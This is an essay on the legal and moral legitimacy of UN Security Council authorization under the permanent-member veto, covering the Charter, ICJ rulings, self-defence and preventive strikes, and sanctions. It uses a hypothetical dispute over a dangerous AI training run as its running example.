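# The legitimacy of UN Security Council authorization under the permanent-member veto

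## The Security Council's powers and the meanings of legitimacy

The UN's 193 member states have given the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can order all of them to stop trading with a country and permit any of them to use force against one. Each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto either kind of decision, so in practice the Council can coerce most states but never these five. Whether its approval still gives anyone a moral right to coerce, or only a legal one, depends partly on how the Council reaches its decisions and partly on what people mean by legitimacy.

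### Membership and voting

Article 23 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization, sets the Council's size at fifteen and names the five permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and no elected member can serve two terms in a row. In 1965, an amendment increased the number of elected seats from six to ten but left the permanent seats unchanged.

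Article 27 of the Charter sets the voting rule. A procedural decision needs nine votes from any members. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so one of the five can defeat a draft that all fourteen others support. This provision is the source of the veto, although the word appears nowhere in the Charter. The five cannot pass a resolution by themselves, since even when they agree they need four elected members to vote with them. Each of them can also block any change to the rule, because under Article 108 no amendment to the Charter takes effect until all five have ratified it.

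Taken literally, the phrase "concurring votes" would let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining. South Africa argued this before the International Court of Justice, because two permanent members had abstained on the resolution that requested the court's opinion. The court rejected the argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*. It held that Council members had long treated an abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution, and that a permanent member that wants to block one has only to vote against it. A permanent member can therefore let a resolution pass without endorsing it, as China and Russia did on 30 September 2025, when the Council approved a multinational force to fight gangs in Haiti. Twelve members voted in favour and none against, and Pakistan also abstained, according to the United Nations' meeting report *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational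 Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025).

The Charter also has a limited rule against judging one's own case. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. This duty does not apply under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force, so the five permanent members are immune from Council coercion because each can veto measures against itself.

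Part of the explanation is that the stakes differ. Under Chapter VI the Council mostly investigates and recommends, so a state that loses a vote suffers little beyond embarrassment, whereas a vote under Chapter VII can lead to a blockade. But *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James 2023) gives a history that suggests the line between the chapters came more from bargaining than from principle. An American plan of December 1943 would have made parties to a dispute abstain even on the use of force, and the British and Chinese governments held similar views. The Soviet Union refused, because it expected to have no friends on the Council while the United States and Britain would have many. American resolve was weakening too. In January 1945 President Roosevelt told an adviser he was worried that a quarrel between the United States and Mexico might reach a Council in which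 his own country had no vote. At Yalta the next month the Americans and the British limited the duty to abstain to peaceful settlement, and the Soviets accepted. The four powers had disagreed over whether a state should keep its veto when its own conduct was at issue, but James stresses that their leaders had all wanted a veto in nearly all other cases.

Even under Chapter VI, states have almost never followed the rule. The research organization Security Council Report, in *In Hindsight* (2014), counted only six states that had ever abstained because of it, the last being Argentina in 1960. The 1971 opinion made the rule easier to avoid by holding that it applies only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists and that particular members are parties to it. When Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft on Ukraine in 2014, no Council member discussed the rule. The rule has gained new significance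 since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Kato (2025) in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*. Reviving it as written, however, would not affect any Chapter VII veto.

### How a coercive resolution works

The Council's standing to act comes from Article 24, in which the member states "confer on" it primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The same article requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles.

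Under Article 39, the Council must next determine that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". A threat to the peace is the least demanding of these, and the drafters deliberately left it undefined. Hurd (2014), in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, describes the finding as a political judgment that does not require the Council to decide that any state has broken the law. The finding also allows the Council to take enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which Article 2(7) exempts from its ban on UN intervention in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. In practice, the Council therefore decides for itself whether a matter is domestic.

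The Council then chooses its measures. Article 41 covers those short of force, such as trade embargoes, the cutting of transport and communications, and the breaking of diplomatic relations. Article 42 covers military action by air, sea or land, which the Charter otherwise forbids states to take except in self-defence and perhaps on a few disputed grounds. The Council may turn to force when it considers that measures under Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it does not have to try sanctions first.

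Articles 25 and 103 give the decision its legal weight. In Article 25 the members agree to accept and carry out what the Council decides, and under Article 103 their obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement. Suppose a government has promised in a trade treaty to sell machinery to a neighbour. Once the Council imposes an embargo on the neighbour, the government must stop selling, and the treaty is no excuse. Nor can it appeal. (Article 103 fits a command of this sort better than it fits a permission, because a state that merely may use force has no Charter obligation to set against its other promises.)

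The Haiti resolution follows this pattern closely. The UN Security Council (2025) first determined that the situation "continues to constitute a threat to international peace and security", then invoked Chapter VII, and then authorized member states to turn an existing mission into the new force. That force was to work closely with Haiti's government, but the Council can use the same formula to authorize a war against a government. In its next resolution, the Council voted unanimously to renew a travel ban, an asset freeze and an arms embargo, and decided that states "shall" take steps against arms trafficking (United Nations, *Security Council Renews Sanctions Regime on Haiti, Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2794 (2025)*). All states must apply these sanctions, whereas none was required to send troops to Haiti.

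The Council authorizes willing states to use force because it has no army. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members were to sign agreements placing forces at the Council's call, and under Article 47 a committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff was to direct them. States never put this into effect, and Hurd doubts whether the obligation still exists. Governments now volunteer troops for each operation and negotiate the terms. Authorization therefore depends on the willingness of states that are able to use force, and very often those states are permanent members. Hurd put the five permanent members' share of world military spending at over 60 per cent.

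### Legality, right and belief

A resolution that the Council adopts by the proper steps normally has *legality*, meaning that it conforms with existing international law. People who call the Council illegitimate seldom dispute this. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two other things they could mean. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has "the right to rule", which includes both making rules and imposing consequences for breaking them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. This belief, more plainly called "perceived legitimacy", can be mistaken. Hurd uses "legitimacy" only for the belief, and cautions that it belongs to a particular audience and that other audiences may not share it.

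Buchanan and Keohane reject what they call the Pedigree View, which holds that the Council is morally legitimate because states created it by treaty and agreed to its rules. They argue that many of the consenting governments abuse their own citizens, and that a government without legitimacy cannot pass it on to the Council. This argument may dismiss consent in general too quickly, but it is enough to show that being lawfully created is different from having a right to rule.

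An act can be lawful, morally right or widely accepted as legitimate without being the other two. In 1999 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked the General Assembly whether a coalition ready to defend the Tutsi of Rwanda on the eve of the 1994 genocide should have stood aside if the Council had not promptly authorized it. *Who Holds the Real Veto*, an article on the use of force without Council approval, quotes the question and answers with "a resounding no". Suppose a permanent member had vetoed the rescue to shield a friendly government. On the usual reading of Article 27, the veto would have been legitimate only in the legal sense, because the state would have had no moral right to leave the victims to their killers and hardly anyone would have believed that it did. Suppose instead that the coalition had intervened despite the veto and most governments had denounced it because they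 feared the precedent. If Annan's question has the answer he seems to have expected, the intervention would have been morally right, though unlawful and widely condemned.

South Africa's rule over Namibia is a real case of legitimacy that rested on belief alone. South Africa went on governing Namibia after the UN had ended its mandate there, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice found its presence illegal and its policy of apartheid a "flagrant violation" of the Charter's purposes and principles. Few would now defend that rule on moral grounds either, but some people accepted it at the time. In a declaration attached to the Court's opinion, its president quoted a 1963 speech in which the South African prime minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, told his parliament that white domination was "the desire of the people", by which he can only have meant white people.

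Ordinary usage blurs these distinctions. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorization, some lawyers called the campaign "illegal yet legitimate". *Who Holds the Real Veto* dismisses the phrase as sophistry on the ground that an illegal act is simply illegal, but an act can break the law and still be morally right or accepted by most people. The phrase leaves open which of the two its users mean, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A Russian draft resolution condemning the bombing failed in the Council by three votes to twelve, which is considerable evidence of what governments were prepared to tolerate but very little evidence of whether NATO had the right to bomb.

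### Permission to coerce and a duty to obey

For Buchanan and Keohane, the right to rule means both that an institution's agents are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that the people under those rules have "content-independent" reasons to follow them, or at least not to get in the way. A reason is content-independent if it holds whatever one thinks of the particular rule. They give the example of a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules and so has a reason to follow even the ones that seem pointless.

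Each of these two elements can exist without the other. A passer-by may take a drunk man's car keys by force if nothing gentler works, but the man has no duty to obey him. The man ought to give up the keys because he is a danger to others, and he would have that reason even if the passer-by had said nothing. A member of the club ought to pay his subscription, but the club may not break down his door to collect it.

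The difference between a permission to enforce and a duty to obey matters most when the target disputes the facts, as targets generally do. If Council approval confers only a permission, the states that enforce a resolution do no wrong, and the target's resistance is wrong only if its underlying conduct is. If the target also has a duty to obey, defiance is itself wrong, even when the target sincerely and reasonably believes that the Council has made a mistake. Such a duty needs a much better justification than a permission does, because it requires a government to set aside its own judgment and defer to a body on which it may have no seat.

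Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard of legitimacy for global institutions than philosophers use for states. On the strong conception, a legitimate state may coerce, may keep rivals out of its territory's affairs, and can expect obedience to all its laws. They think this is too strong for global institutions, which generally lack coercive power. That seems a fair description of the World Trade Organization, but it fits the Security Council poorly. They place the Council in the same category, yet it can demand obedience under Article 25 and take military action under Article 42. An institution could pass their test, and deserve support and reform rather than abolition, without having shown that it has the right to authorize killing.

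### A hypothetical case

An invented case helps keep these questions apart. A state that is not a permanent member hosts a training run, the long computation on thousands of specialized chips that produces an AI model. Several governments believe the run could produce an AI that nobody could control. The host government thinks the fear is exaggerated. It has broken no treaty and attacked no one. The worried governments ask the Council for (a) a demand that the host admit inspectors, (b) an embargo on chip sales to the host, and (c) authorization for a military strike on the data centre.

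Assume that the Council could lawfully find a threat to the peace here, which is a separate question. The inspection demand would then bind the host under Article 25, but its moral force would depend almost entirely on whether the host has a duty to obey. Without that duty, the demand would be a request backed by a threat. An embargo under Article 41 would also affect others. Exporting states would have to give up sales regardless of their trade agreements, and hospitals and universities in the host country might go without chips unrelated to the training run. Authorizing the strike would not oblige any state to carry it out, and the host's obedience would hardly matter. The attackers would need a permission good enough to justify the deaths of technicians and neighbours who had no part in the decision.

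If the same data centre were on a permanent member's territory, the Council could not adopt any of the three over that member's objection, however strong the evidence of danger. A host state with a close ally among the five permanent members might be equally protected from Council action.

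## Exclusive legal authority: whether only the Council can license coercion

A permanent member's veto would matter much less if states had other lawful ways to coerce one another. The broadest view, the exclusivity claim, is that authorization under Chapter VII is the only lawful basis for coercing a state. White (2004), in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq*, comes close to this view. He assigns the decision to "impose economic sanctions or authorize military action" against threats to the peace to the Council, with perhaps a subsidiary role for the General Assembly. He argues that in 1945 the founding states gave the Council powers that no state has since held on its own and that arguably no state ever had.

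The argument for the claim has three premises:

1. Article 2(4) of the Charter bans the threat or use of force.
2. The Charter names few exceptions to the ban.
3. None of them, apart from Council authorization, covers the measure in question.

If all three are true, only the Council can permit the measure. But the argument applies only to force or the threat of it. It is strong for a missile strike but largely irrelevant to an embargo, since refusing to trade with a country is not a use of armed force.

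### The ban on force

Article 2(4) forbids UN members to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. A government planning a quick raid might argue that the ban doesn't apply because it wants neither its neighbour's land nor a new regime there. Britain similarly claimed in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that it had a right to enter Albanian waters to secure evidence for a tribunal. The International Court of Justice rejected this as "the manifestation of a policy of force" and warned that such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States", a ruling it quoted in a 1986 judgment. The alternative to five powerful states holding vetoes over the use of force might likewise be a rule that lets any sufficiently powerful state police the others as it likes.

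The ban also covers threats. If bombing a laboratory would be unlawful, a government that threatens to bomb it unless inspectors are let in has probably broken the law, even if it never attacks.

A few states also cannot create a new exception to the ban on the use of force by agreeing among themselves. Gill (2025), in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran*, notes that lawyers widely regard the ban as a peremptory norm, the highest kind of rule in international law. All or nearly all states would have to accept a new exception before it became law.

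### Consent and regional organizations

*Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) lists the two usual exceptions to the prohibition on force: Council authorization under Article 42, and necessary and proportionate self-defence under Article 51. The United Kingdom has claimed a further exception for humanitarian emergencies, but D'Alessandra calls that position an outlier.

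Consent is missing from the list, although it has much the same effect. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, includes it among the circumstances that stop an act from being wrongful in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). If a government invites foreign troops or inspectors onto its territory, they need no resolution. But the invitation has to come from the government. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice refused to extend the rule to requests from an opposition group, because any state could then intervene in any other at any moment.

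Regional organizations cannot authorize force in the Council's place. Under Article 53, they may take no "enforcement action" without the Council's authorization, apart from an old exception for measures against the enemy states of the Second World War. It is less clear whether "enforcement action" includes economic sanctions. Article 50 lets a state consult the Council if "preventive or enforcement measures" cause it special economic problems, which suggests that the drafters considered embargoes a kind of enforcement. But if Article 53 covers sanctions, a regional organization needs permission for something that each of its members may usually do alone. That odd result is a good reason to read the article as limited to force.

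### Self-defence and the timing of an attack

Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. A state under attack can therefore fight back without the Council's permission, though it must immediately report its actions to the Council. White points out that the founders kept this right because they knew the Council might fail to act. A veto cannot take this right away, but it can help a permanent member abuse the right, because a member that claims to be defending itself can block any resolution requiring it to stop.

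The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that arming rebels may be unlawful but is not an armed attack, which requires violence of greater scale and effect. Nicaragua had sued the United States for mining its ports and supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. The United States replied that it was defending El Salvador and other neighbours, because Nicaragua was arming rebels there. The Court also held that a state cannot decide on its own to defend another; the victim must first declare itself attacked and ask for help. El Salvador did not publicly do so until August 1984, years after the American operations began.

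The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* cites the Court's judgment in support of a strict reading of Article 51. But the Court expressly declined to say whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the point.

Lawyers disagree more about whether a state may use force before it is attacked than about any other part of the right of self-defence. They usually call force pre-emptive, or anticipatory, when an attack is about to happen, and preventive when an adversary has or may soon have the means to attack at some unknown date. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, holds that even pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful without the Council's authorization. According to Schmitt in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation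 Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, the prevailing view allows a state to act first against an armed attack if force is necessary and proportionate. Those who favour this wider reading can cite Judge Schwebel's dissent in the Nicaragua case, quoted in Karnavas's *The Israeli Strike on Iran*. Schwebel did not accept that Article 51 had eliminated the older customary right of self-defence.

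The classic test of necessity comes from letters that the United States and Britain exchanged after British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in 1837. Under this test, the danger must leave "no choice of means". According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, this means that diplomacy and other peaceful options must be unavailable or exhausted.

A few states and scholars would drop the requirement that the attack be close in time, at least where nuclear weapons are involved. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026), a paper defending the 2026 strikes on Iran, argues that a threat becomes imminent when the technical window for preventing a catastrophe is about to close. Gill objects that this would make self-defence virtually the same as preventive war. He does not insist on a literal reading of imminence,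 but he requires persuasive evidence that the adversary can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, has taken concrete steps towards one, and cannot be stopped by other means.

In 2004 a panel of former statesmen, which Kofi Annan had appointed after the invasion of Iraq, endorsed the view that states may act alone against an imminent attack but should take grave, more distant dangers to the Council, which can authorize preventive force. White notes that even the lawyer Christopher Greenwood, a modern advocate of anticipatory self-defence, accepts that the Council, but not individual states, may act against threats that are not imminent.

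A 2005 essay in The American Interest argues that the panel's division between imminent and distant threats belongs to a time when an invader had to mobilize a mass army. A government with nuclear missiles can use them with little or no warning, so by the time an attack is visibly imminent it may be too late to stop it. The essay also criticizes the panel for having no answer for cases where the Council refuses to act. Both points have force, but a shorter warning time does not show that each government should be the judge of distant dangers to itself. The essay does not claim this either. It calls unilateral decisions problematic when a threat is global, because states perceive risk very differently.

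### Osirak and Resolution 487

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the clearest case in which the Council had to judge a preventive strike. Iraq had bought the reactor from France in the late 1970s, and Israeli intelligence assumed it was meant to make plutonium for weapons. Israel bombed it on 7 June 1981. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487* (1981), the Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States, Israel's close ally.

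The resolution relied heavily on Iraq's record under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by which most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Iraq had been a member since 1970, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, had testified that they were working satisfactorily. Israel had never joined the treaty. The Council affirmed the right of all states to peaceful nuclear programmes, considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", and called on Israel to open its own facilities to inspection. It imposed no sanctions and gave Iraq no means of collecting the redress.

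A later article in Just Security quotes the American legal position, which was that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the mere "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" could not justify defensive force. The United States thus directly rejected preventive self-defence, even though it was a friend of the state that had invoked it.

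One resolution by a political body does not settle the law as a court's judgment might. Nor did the Council explain what Iraq would have had to do before Israel could lawfully strike. Its emphasis on the inspections also allows the argument that a state which hides a weapons programme deserves less protection. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected reactor that Syria had not reported, with little public outcry. Gill thinks this did not change the law. Both governments kept the matter quiet, Israel claimed no right to destroy other countries' weapons programmes, and silence does not show that states consider an act lawful.

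Governments have rarely claimed a preventive right when it would have suited them, which is perhaps more telling. The United States announced a doctrine of preventive force in 2002, but its legal argument for invading Iraq the next year was that Iraq had breached a Council ceasefire resolution, as Just Security points out. Cohen and Shany, also writing in Just Security, see Israel's 2025 strikes on Iran as part of a continuing armed conflict and reject a right of preventive self-defence. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) reports that the United States invoked Article 51 for its 2026 strikes on Iran, so the consensus may be weaker than it was in 1981. Still, a government that presents its strike as self-defence accepts the existing exception and interprets it more broadly.

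Some unlawful force may be excusable. Gill suggests the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 as a possible example, because there was almost no prospect of a negotiated settlement and the United States used no more force than the emergency required. But an excuse depends on other governments' tolerance after the event, so a state has to act without knowing whether it will be excused.

### Pressure without force

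The exclusivity claim fails for most measures that involve no force. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) observes that since 1945 states have continued to use economic sanctions, travel bans and the denial of overflight against governments they feel threatened by. Lawyers call such acts *retorsion* if they are unfriendly but break no obligation. The International Law Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures* gives restrictions on diplomatic contact, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. A state needs no legal excuse for retorsion, even if the target has done nothing wrong.

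Whether an embargo counts as retorsion depends on what the state imposing it has promised. The United States stopped its economic aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent, and in May 1985 banned all trade with it. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful individually, but argued that together they broke the customary principle of non-intervention. That principle forbids states to coerce one another over matters that each may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The International Court of Justice found no breach of the principle, and held that a state may stop trading when it sees fit unless a treaty or some other legal obligation requires it to continue.

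The two countries had such a treaty. In 1956 they had promised each other freedom of commerce and a year's notice before ending the treaty, so the embargo was unlawful. The treaty did exempt measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests, but the Court held that the United States could not be the sole judge of what was necessary. Nicaragua's policies had been much the same for four years, and nobody had shown why they required an embargo in 1985. Other treaties leave governments more discretion. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade exempts action that a state itself "considers" necessary for its essential security, though lawyers dispute how far a tribunal may review such a decision.

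Governments that object in principle to unilateral sanctions can cite texts such as a 1972 resolution of the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, which reaffirmed a duty not to use economic or political measures to coerce another state and obtain advantages from it. The International Court of Justice quoted this resolution in the Nicaragua case and still found that the US economic measures did not breach the customary rule of non-intervention. But its finding covered only those measures, and it might rule differently on an attempt to starve a country into changing its form of government.

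Export controls are usually easier to defend than other sanctions because a government is deciding what may leave its own territory. Disputes begin when it also tries to stop foreign companies from selling goods they made abroad with its technology. Those companies' home governments can reply that they, too, have a right to decide who their firms trade with.

A *countermeasure* is an act that would be unlawful if the target had not broken the law first. For example, a state wronged by its neighbour might freeze the neighbour's assets despite a treaty that protects them. According to the commentary on *Countermeasures*, the state must first demand that the neighbour comply with the law and offer to negotiate. The freeze must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and meant to end the wrong and obtain reparation, not to punish. Countermeasures cannot involve force. If the state has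 misjudged the neighbour's conduct, the freeze is itself unlawful. Special rules can restrict countermeasures further, as in the World Trade Organization, whose members need authorization from its dispute system before they retaliate.

It is uncertain whether a state that has not itself been injured may take countermeasures. The Commission described the practice as "embryonic" and left the question open. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the acts alleged against Nicaragua could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by their victims, such as El Salvador, and not by the United States. The limit protects weak states from self-appointed enforcers, but it is poorly suited to dangers that threaten everyone, because there may be no victim until the harm is done.

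### The law applied to the training run

The host in the hypothetical AI case has broken no treaty and attacked no one, but other governments want inspections, a chip embargo and, if necessary, a strike on its data centre.

States need no resolution to ask for inspections, and inspectors can go in if the host agrees. States may offer aid or computer chips in return for access, and withhold both if the host refuses. They may not threaten to bomb the site, and they may not send in a team uninvited, because that would be too close to Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters. If the host refuses and has no treaty obligation to admit inspectors, only the Council can legally oblige it to admit them.

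Governments can also begin an embargo without the Council. Each exporter can stop its own sales unless a trade agreement forbids it, in which case it would have to rely on a security exception or give notice and wait. Exporters could not easily call the embargo a countermeasure, because the host has committed no clear breach. They might argue that the host has failed in a duty to prevent developments on its territory from endangering others. The essay in The American Interest argued for a norm of this sort in 2005, but relying on it would carry considerable legal risk. The Council can remove that risk by overriding the trade agreements, and it can oblige reluctant exporters to join the embargo. Its involvement may add little if a handful of willing countries make nearly all the advanced chips, but the embargo could fail without it if the host has other suppliers. Intercepting those suppliers'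 ships would be a different matter, because Article 42 lists blockade among the military measures.

The strike does need the Council's authorization, because the host is not planning an attack and the other governments fear an accident. Even the permissive approach to self-defence that Gill describes and rejects relies on a record of hostility and the capacity to attack within the foreseeable future. Those who make the closing-window argument about Iran also assume an enemy who might use the weapon. The case for self-defence under Article 51 is weaker against a reckless host with no hostile intentions than it was against Iraq in 1981.

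Some opponents of advanced AI have tried to write a broader right into a treaty. *Article XII* of a draft on the website If Anyone Builds It states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against the development of artificial superintelligence. It would let each party sabotage or destroy the hardware, even in countries that have not joined. Parties would first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Council, but could skip all of these in an emergency. States that signed would arguably have consented in advance, although it is doubtful whether that consent would still count if a government withdrew it just before a strike. A state that had not signed would not have consented, so a strike on it would remain unlawful unless almost every government came to accept the new exception.

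The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* judges that most cyber operations against a rival's AI would fall below the threshold of force. Covert saboteurs would then not need to claim self-defence, but the state hosting the AI could still accuse them of violating its sovereignty or intervening in its affairs. They could not defend the operation as a countermeasure, because that state had not broken the law first.

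The exclusivity claim therefore holds for force used against a state without its consent when no armed attack from that state is under way or, on the prevailing view, imminent. A preventive strike on a data centre falls into this category, so a single veto would leave it without a legal basis. The claim is wrong about sanctions and export controls, which states may often impose on their own. For these measures, the Council's special power is to require other states to take part.

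## Sources of authority: consent, outside scrutiny and peace among the great powers

The law gives the Council a monopoly on licensing preventive force, but unjust laws can create monopolies too, so it takes a further reason to show that Council approval changes what is morally permissible. The best candidates for a further reason are that states agreed to obey the Council, that governments are poor judges of their own cases, and that the veto keeps the great powers from fighting one another. Consent, if it was genuine, gives the target a duty to obey. Outside scrutiny gives the states that use force better grounds for thinking they are right, but does not oblige the target to submit. The need for peace among the great powers mainly explains why the Council should leave some states alone.

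### Consent

By joining the UN, 193 states agreed under Article 25 of its Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. A government under a Council embargo has agreed to the procedure that produced it, just as a football club that joins a league agrees to accept the referee's decisions, even wrong ones. A coalition acting on its own initiative cannot claim that its target gave such consent.

Consent could also explain where the Council's powers came from. White argued that the founders gave it powers that arguably no state had ever held, which is puzzling because people cannot normally give away what they do not have. *Who Holds the Real Veto* avoids the puzzle by inferring from Article 24 that each state must have had a right to use force before delegating it to the Council. But states could have created the Council's powers without having had that right. The members of a club can set up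 a committee to fine them even though none of them had any right to fine the others, because each accepts the committee's power over himself. If states created the Council's powers in this way, the Council has authority only over the states that consented, and that authority depends heavily on the quality of their consent.

According to Diplomatic Courier's *The UN Legitimacy Series Part IV The Security Council*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano finds that the Council meets two of the three traditional tests of legitimacy, because it has worthwhile aims and states choose to take part in it, but does not meet the democratic test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa are more demanding, holding that few theorists, if any, would accept the consent of states as enough by itself.

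One difficulty is that a state must take the Charter as it stands, including Article 25 and the veto, which the great powers had settled among themselves before most of the founders met. Buchanan and Keohane argue that joining an institution is hardly voluntary when a weak state would be seriously harmed by staying out. Their example is the World Trade Organization, which a country needs to join to trade effectively. The UN is a less clear case, since Switzerland managed well enough without joining until 2002. But staying out gives a state little protection from the Council, because Article 2(6) requires the organization to ensure that non-members also follow its principles as far as peace requires. Joining therefore does not really amount to accepting the Council's coercion, since a state faces much the same coercion either way.

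Consent can bind a state even when the terms are fixed. People buy insurance on terms they had no part in drafting, and the contract binds them if the terms are fair and they could have gone elsewhere. A state seeking worldwide collective security has nowhere else to go, so whether its consent is binding depends mostly on whether the terms are fair.

The Charter also has no clause on withdrawal, whereas the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, let members leave on two years' notice. In practice a member could probably leave. Nobody tried to stop Indonesia when it announced its withdrawal in January 1965, and it returned the following year. The more serious problem is how long a single act of consent can last. Scherz and Zysset, in *The UN Security Council, Normative Legitimacy and the Challenge of Specificity*, object that one ratification binds all of a state's future generations, even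 if the Council's powers change. Those powers have grown. In 2001 the Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, and in 2004 it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups. A government that ratified the Charter in 1945 had agreed to a body that would deal with particular crises, and could hardly have foreseen that the Council would also write general laws.

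Taking part in the only available forum is weak evidence of approval, although defenders can reply that states continually renew their consent by paying their dues, campaigning for elected seats and bringing complaints to the Council. According to Chesterman (2025), in *Untied Nations?*, the African Union has held since 2005 that the veto should not exist, but that while it does, Africa should have two permanent seats with vetoes "as a matter of common justice". Its members accept that the Council has power and want a share of it, but this does not mean they agree that the arrangement is fair.

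Many peoples had no chance to consent in 1945. According to the United Nations, 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, then lived in territories dependent on colonial powers. Britain and France, which ruled many of them, received permanent seats. The usual answer is that these peoples consented later, when they joined the UN as sovereign states. The United Nations' *Decolonization* (2013) counts nearly 100 such nations formerly under colonial rule or trusteeship. This answer is strengthened by the fact that the new members did not just accept the Council as it was. Chesterman attributes its enlargement in 1965 to decolonization, which had nearly doubled the UN's membership. But the new members gained only elected seats. A newly independent country also badly needed UN membership, if only to show that it was a state like any other, so it was in a poor position to hold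 out for better terms.

Even if a government consents freely, the people who live under it have not consented themselves, and an embargo may put a factory worker out of a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply that states, for all their faults, are far more responsive to individuals than any other institution that could speak for them internationally. That is probably true, but it helps least for people under the kind of government that the Council often sanctions. Citizens of democracies have a weaker version of the same complaint, because their wishes may have little influence after passing through a parliament, a foreign ministry and an ambassador in New York.

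Christiano's own solution is a stricter standard of consent, under which international institutions are legitimate to the extent that highly representative states have accepted them after fair negotiation, provided that the institutions do not systematically undermine basic human interests. Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, describes this as a double aggregation: authority begins with the moral claims of individuals, and the consent of their states then passes it on to international bodies. The Council does badly by this standard, because many of its founders were dictatorships or empires and the negotiation was very unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the present international system would be "not very legitimate", though perhaps legitimate to some degree. It also allows others to disregard a state's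 refusal to join when the refusal is unreasonable or irrational. This is sensible where an institution prevents a catastrophe, but the institution's authority then comes mainly from the importance of its task and very little from consent.

A modest version of the argument still holds. A government that joined willingly, and has voted for or helped to enforce sanctions on others, cannot fairly reject the whole procedure when it becomes the target. It has some reason to comply even if it thinks the Council has made a mistake. But that reason is about fairness between governments, and does not obviously extend to the people a strike would kill.

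Authorization releases other states from their duty not to attack the target, but does not order the target to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether waiving a duty is easier to justify than imposing one, and doubts that the difference matters much when the effects on people are so large. Moreover, states owe this duty to the target and its people, and a third party cannot ordinarily waive a duty owed to someone else, just as my neighbour cannot give you permission to enter my house. Either the target gave the Council this power by consenting, or it forfeited its protection through its own conduct. In the second case the Council is acting more like a judge than a legislator, and should be assessed on how well it judges.

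### Outside scrutiny

A government that wants to attack another has reasons to exaggerate the danger, and may come to believe its own exaggerations. To obtain a Security Council resolution, it will usually have to persuade some governments that gain nothing from the attack and one or two that would be happy to see it fail. If these governments agree that the danger is real, their agreement is evidence that it is. This evidence matters morally because a state may not kill people on mere suspicion, and better grounds give it a stronger claim to act.

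The political scientist Thompson gives the fullest account of how such approval carries information in *Coercion Through IOs*, which aims to explain states' behaviour, not to justify it. He asks why a powerful state would go to the Council when it has enough troops of its own and could act faster without permission. His answer draws on research on committees in the United States Congress. A legislature learns most from a committee whose members have varied interests and whose middle member has views close to those of the chamber's middle member. Other legislators learn very little from an agriculture committee's support for a farm subsidy if every member represents farmers, but much more if the committee includes city members who dislike subsidies.

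In Thompson's comparison, a coalition of the willing resembles the committee of farmers. Its members joined because they already agreed with the state leading it, so their support adds almost nothing to that state's own word. A regional organization's support adds somewhat more. The Security Council's support adds the most, because its fifteen members come from different regions and have different strategic interests, and because the Council often forces even a superpower to change its plans.

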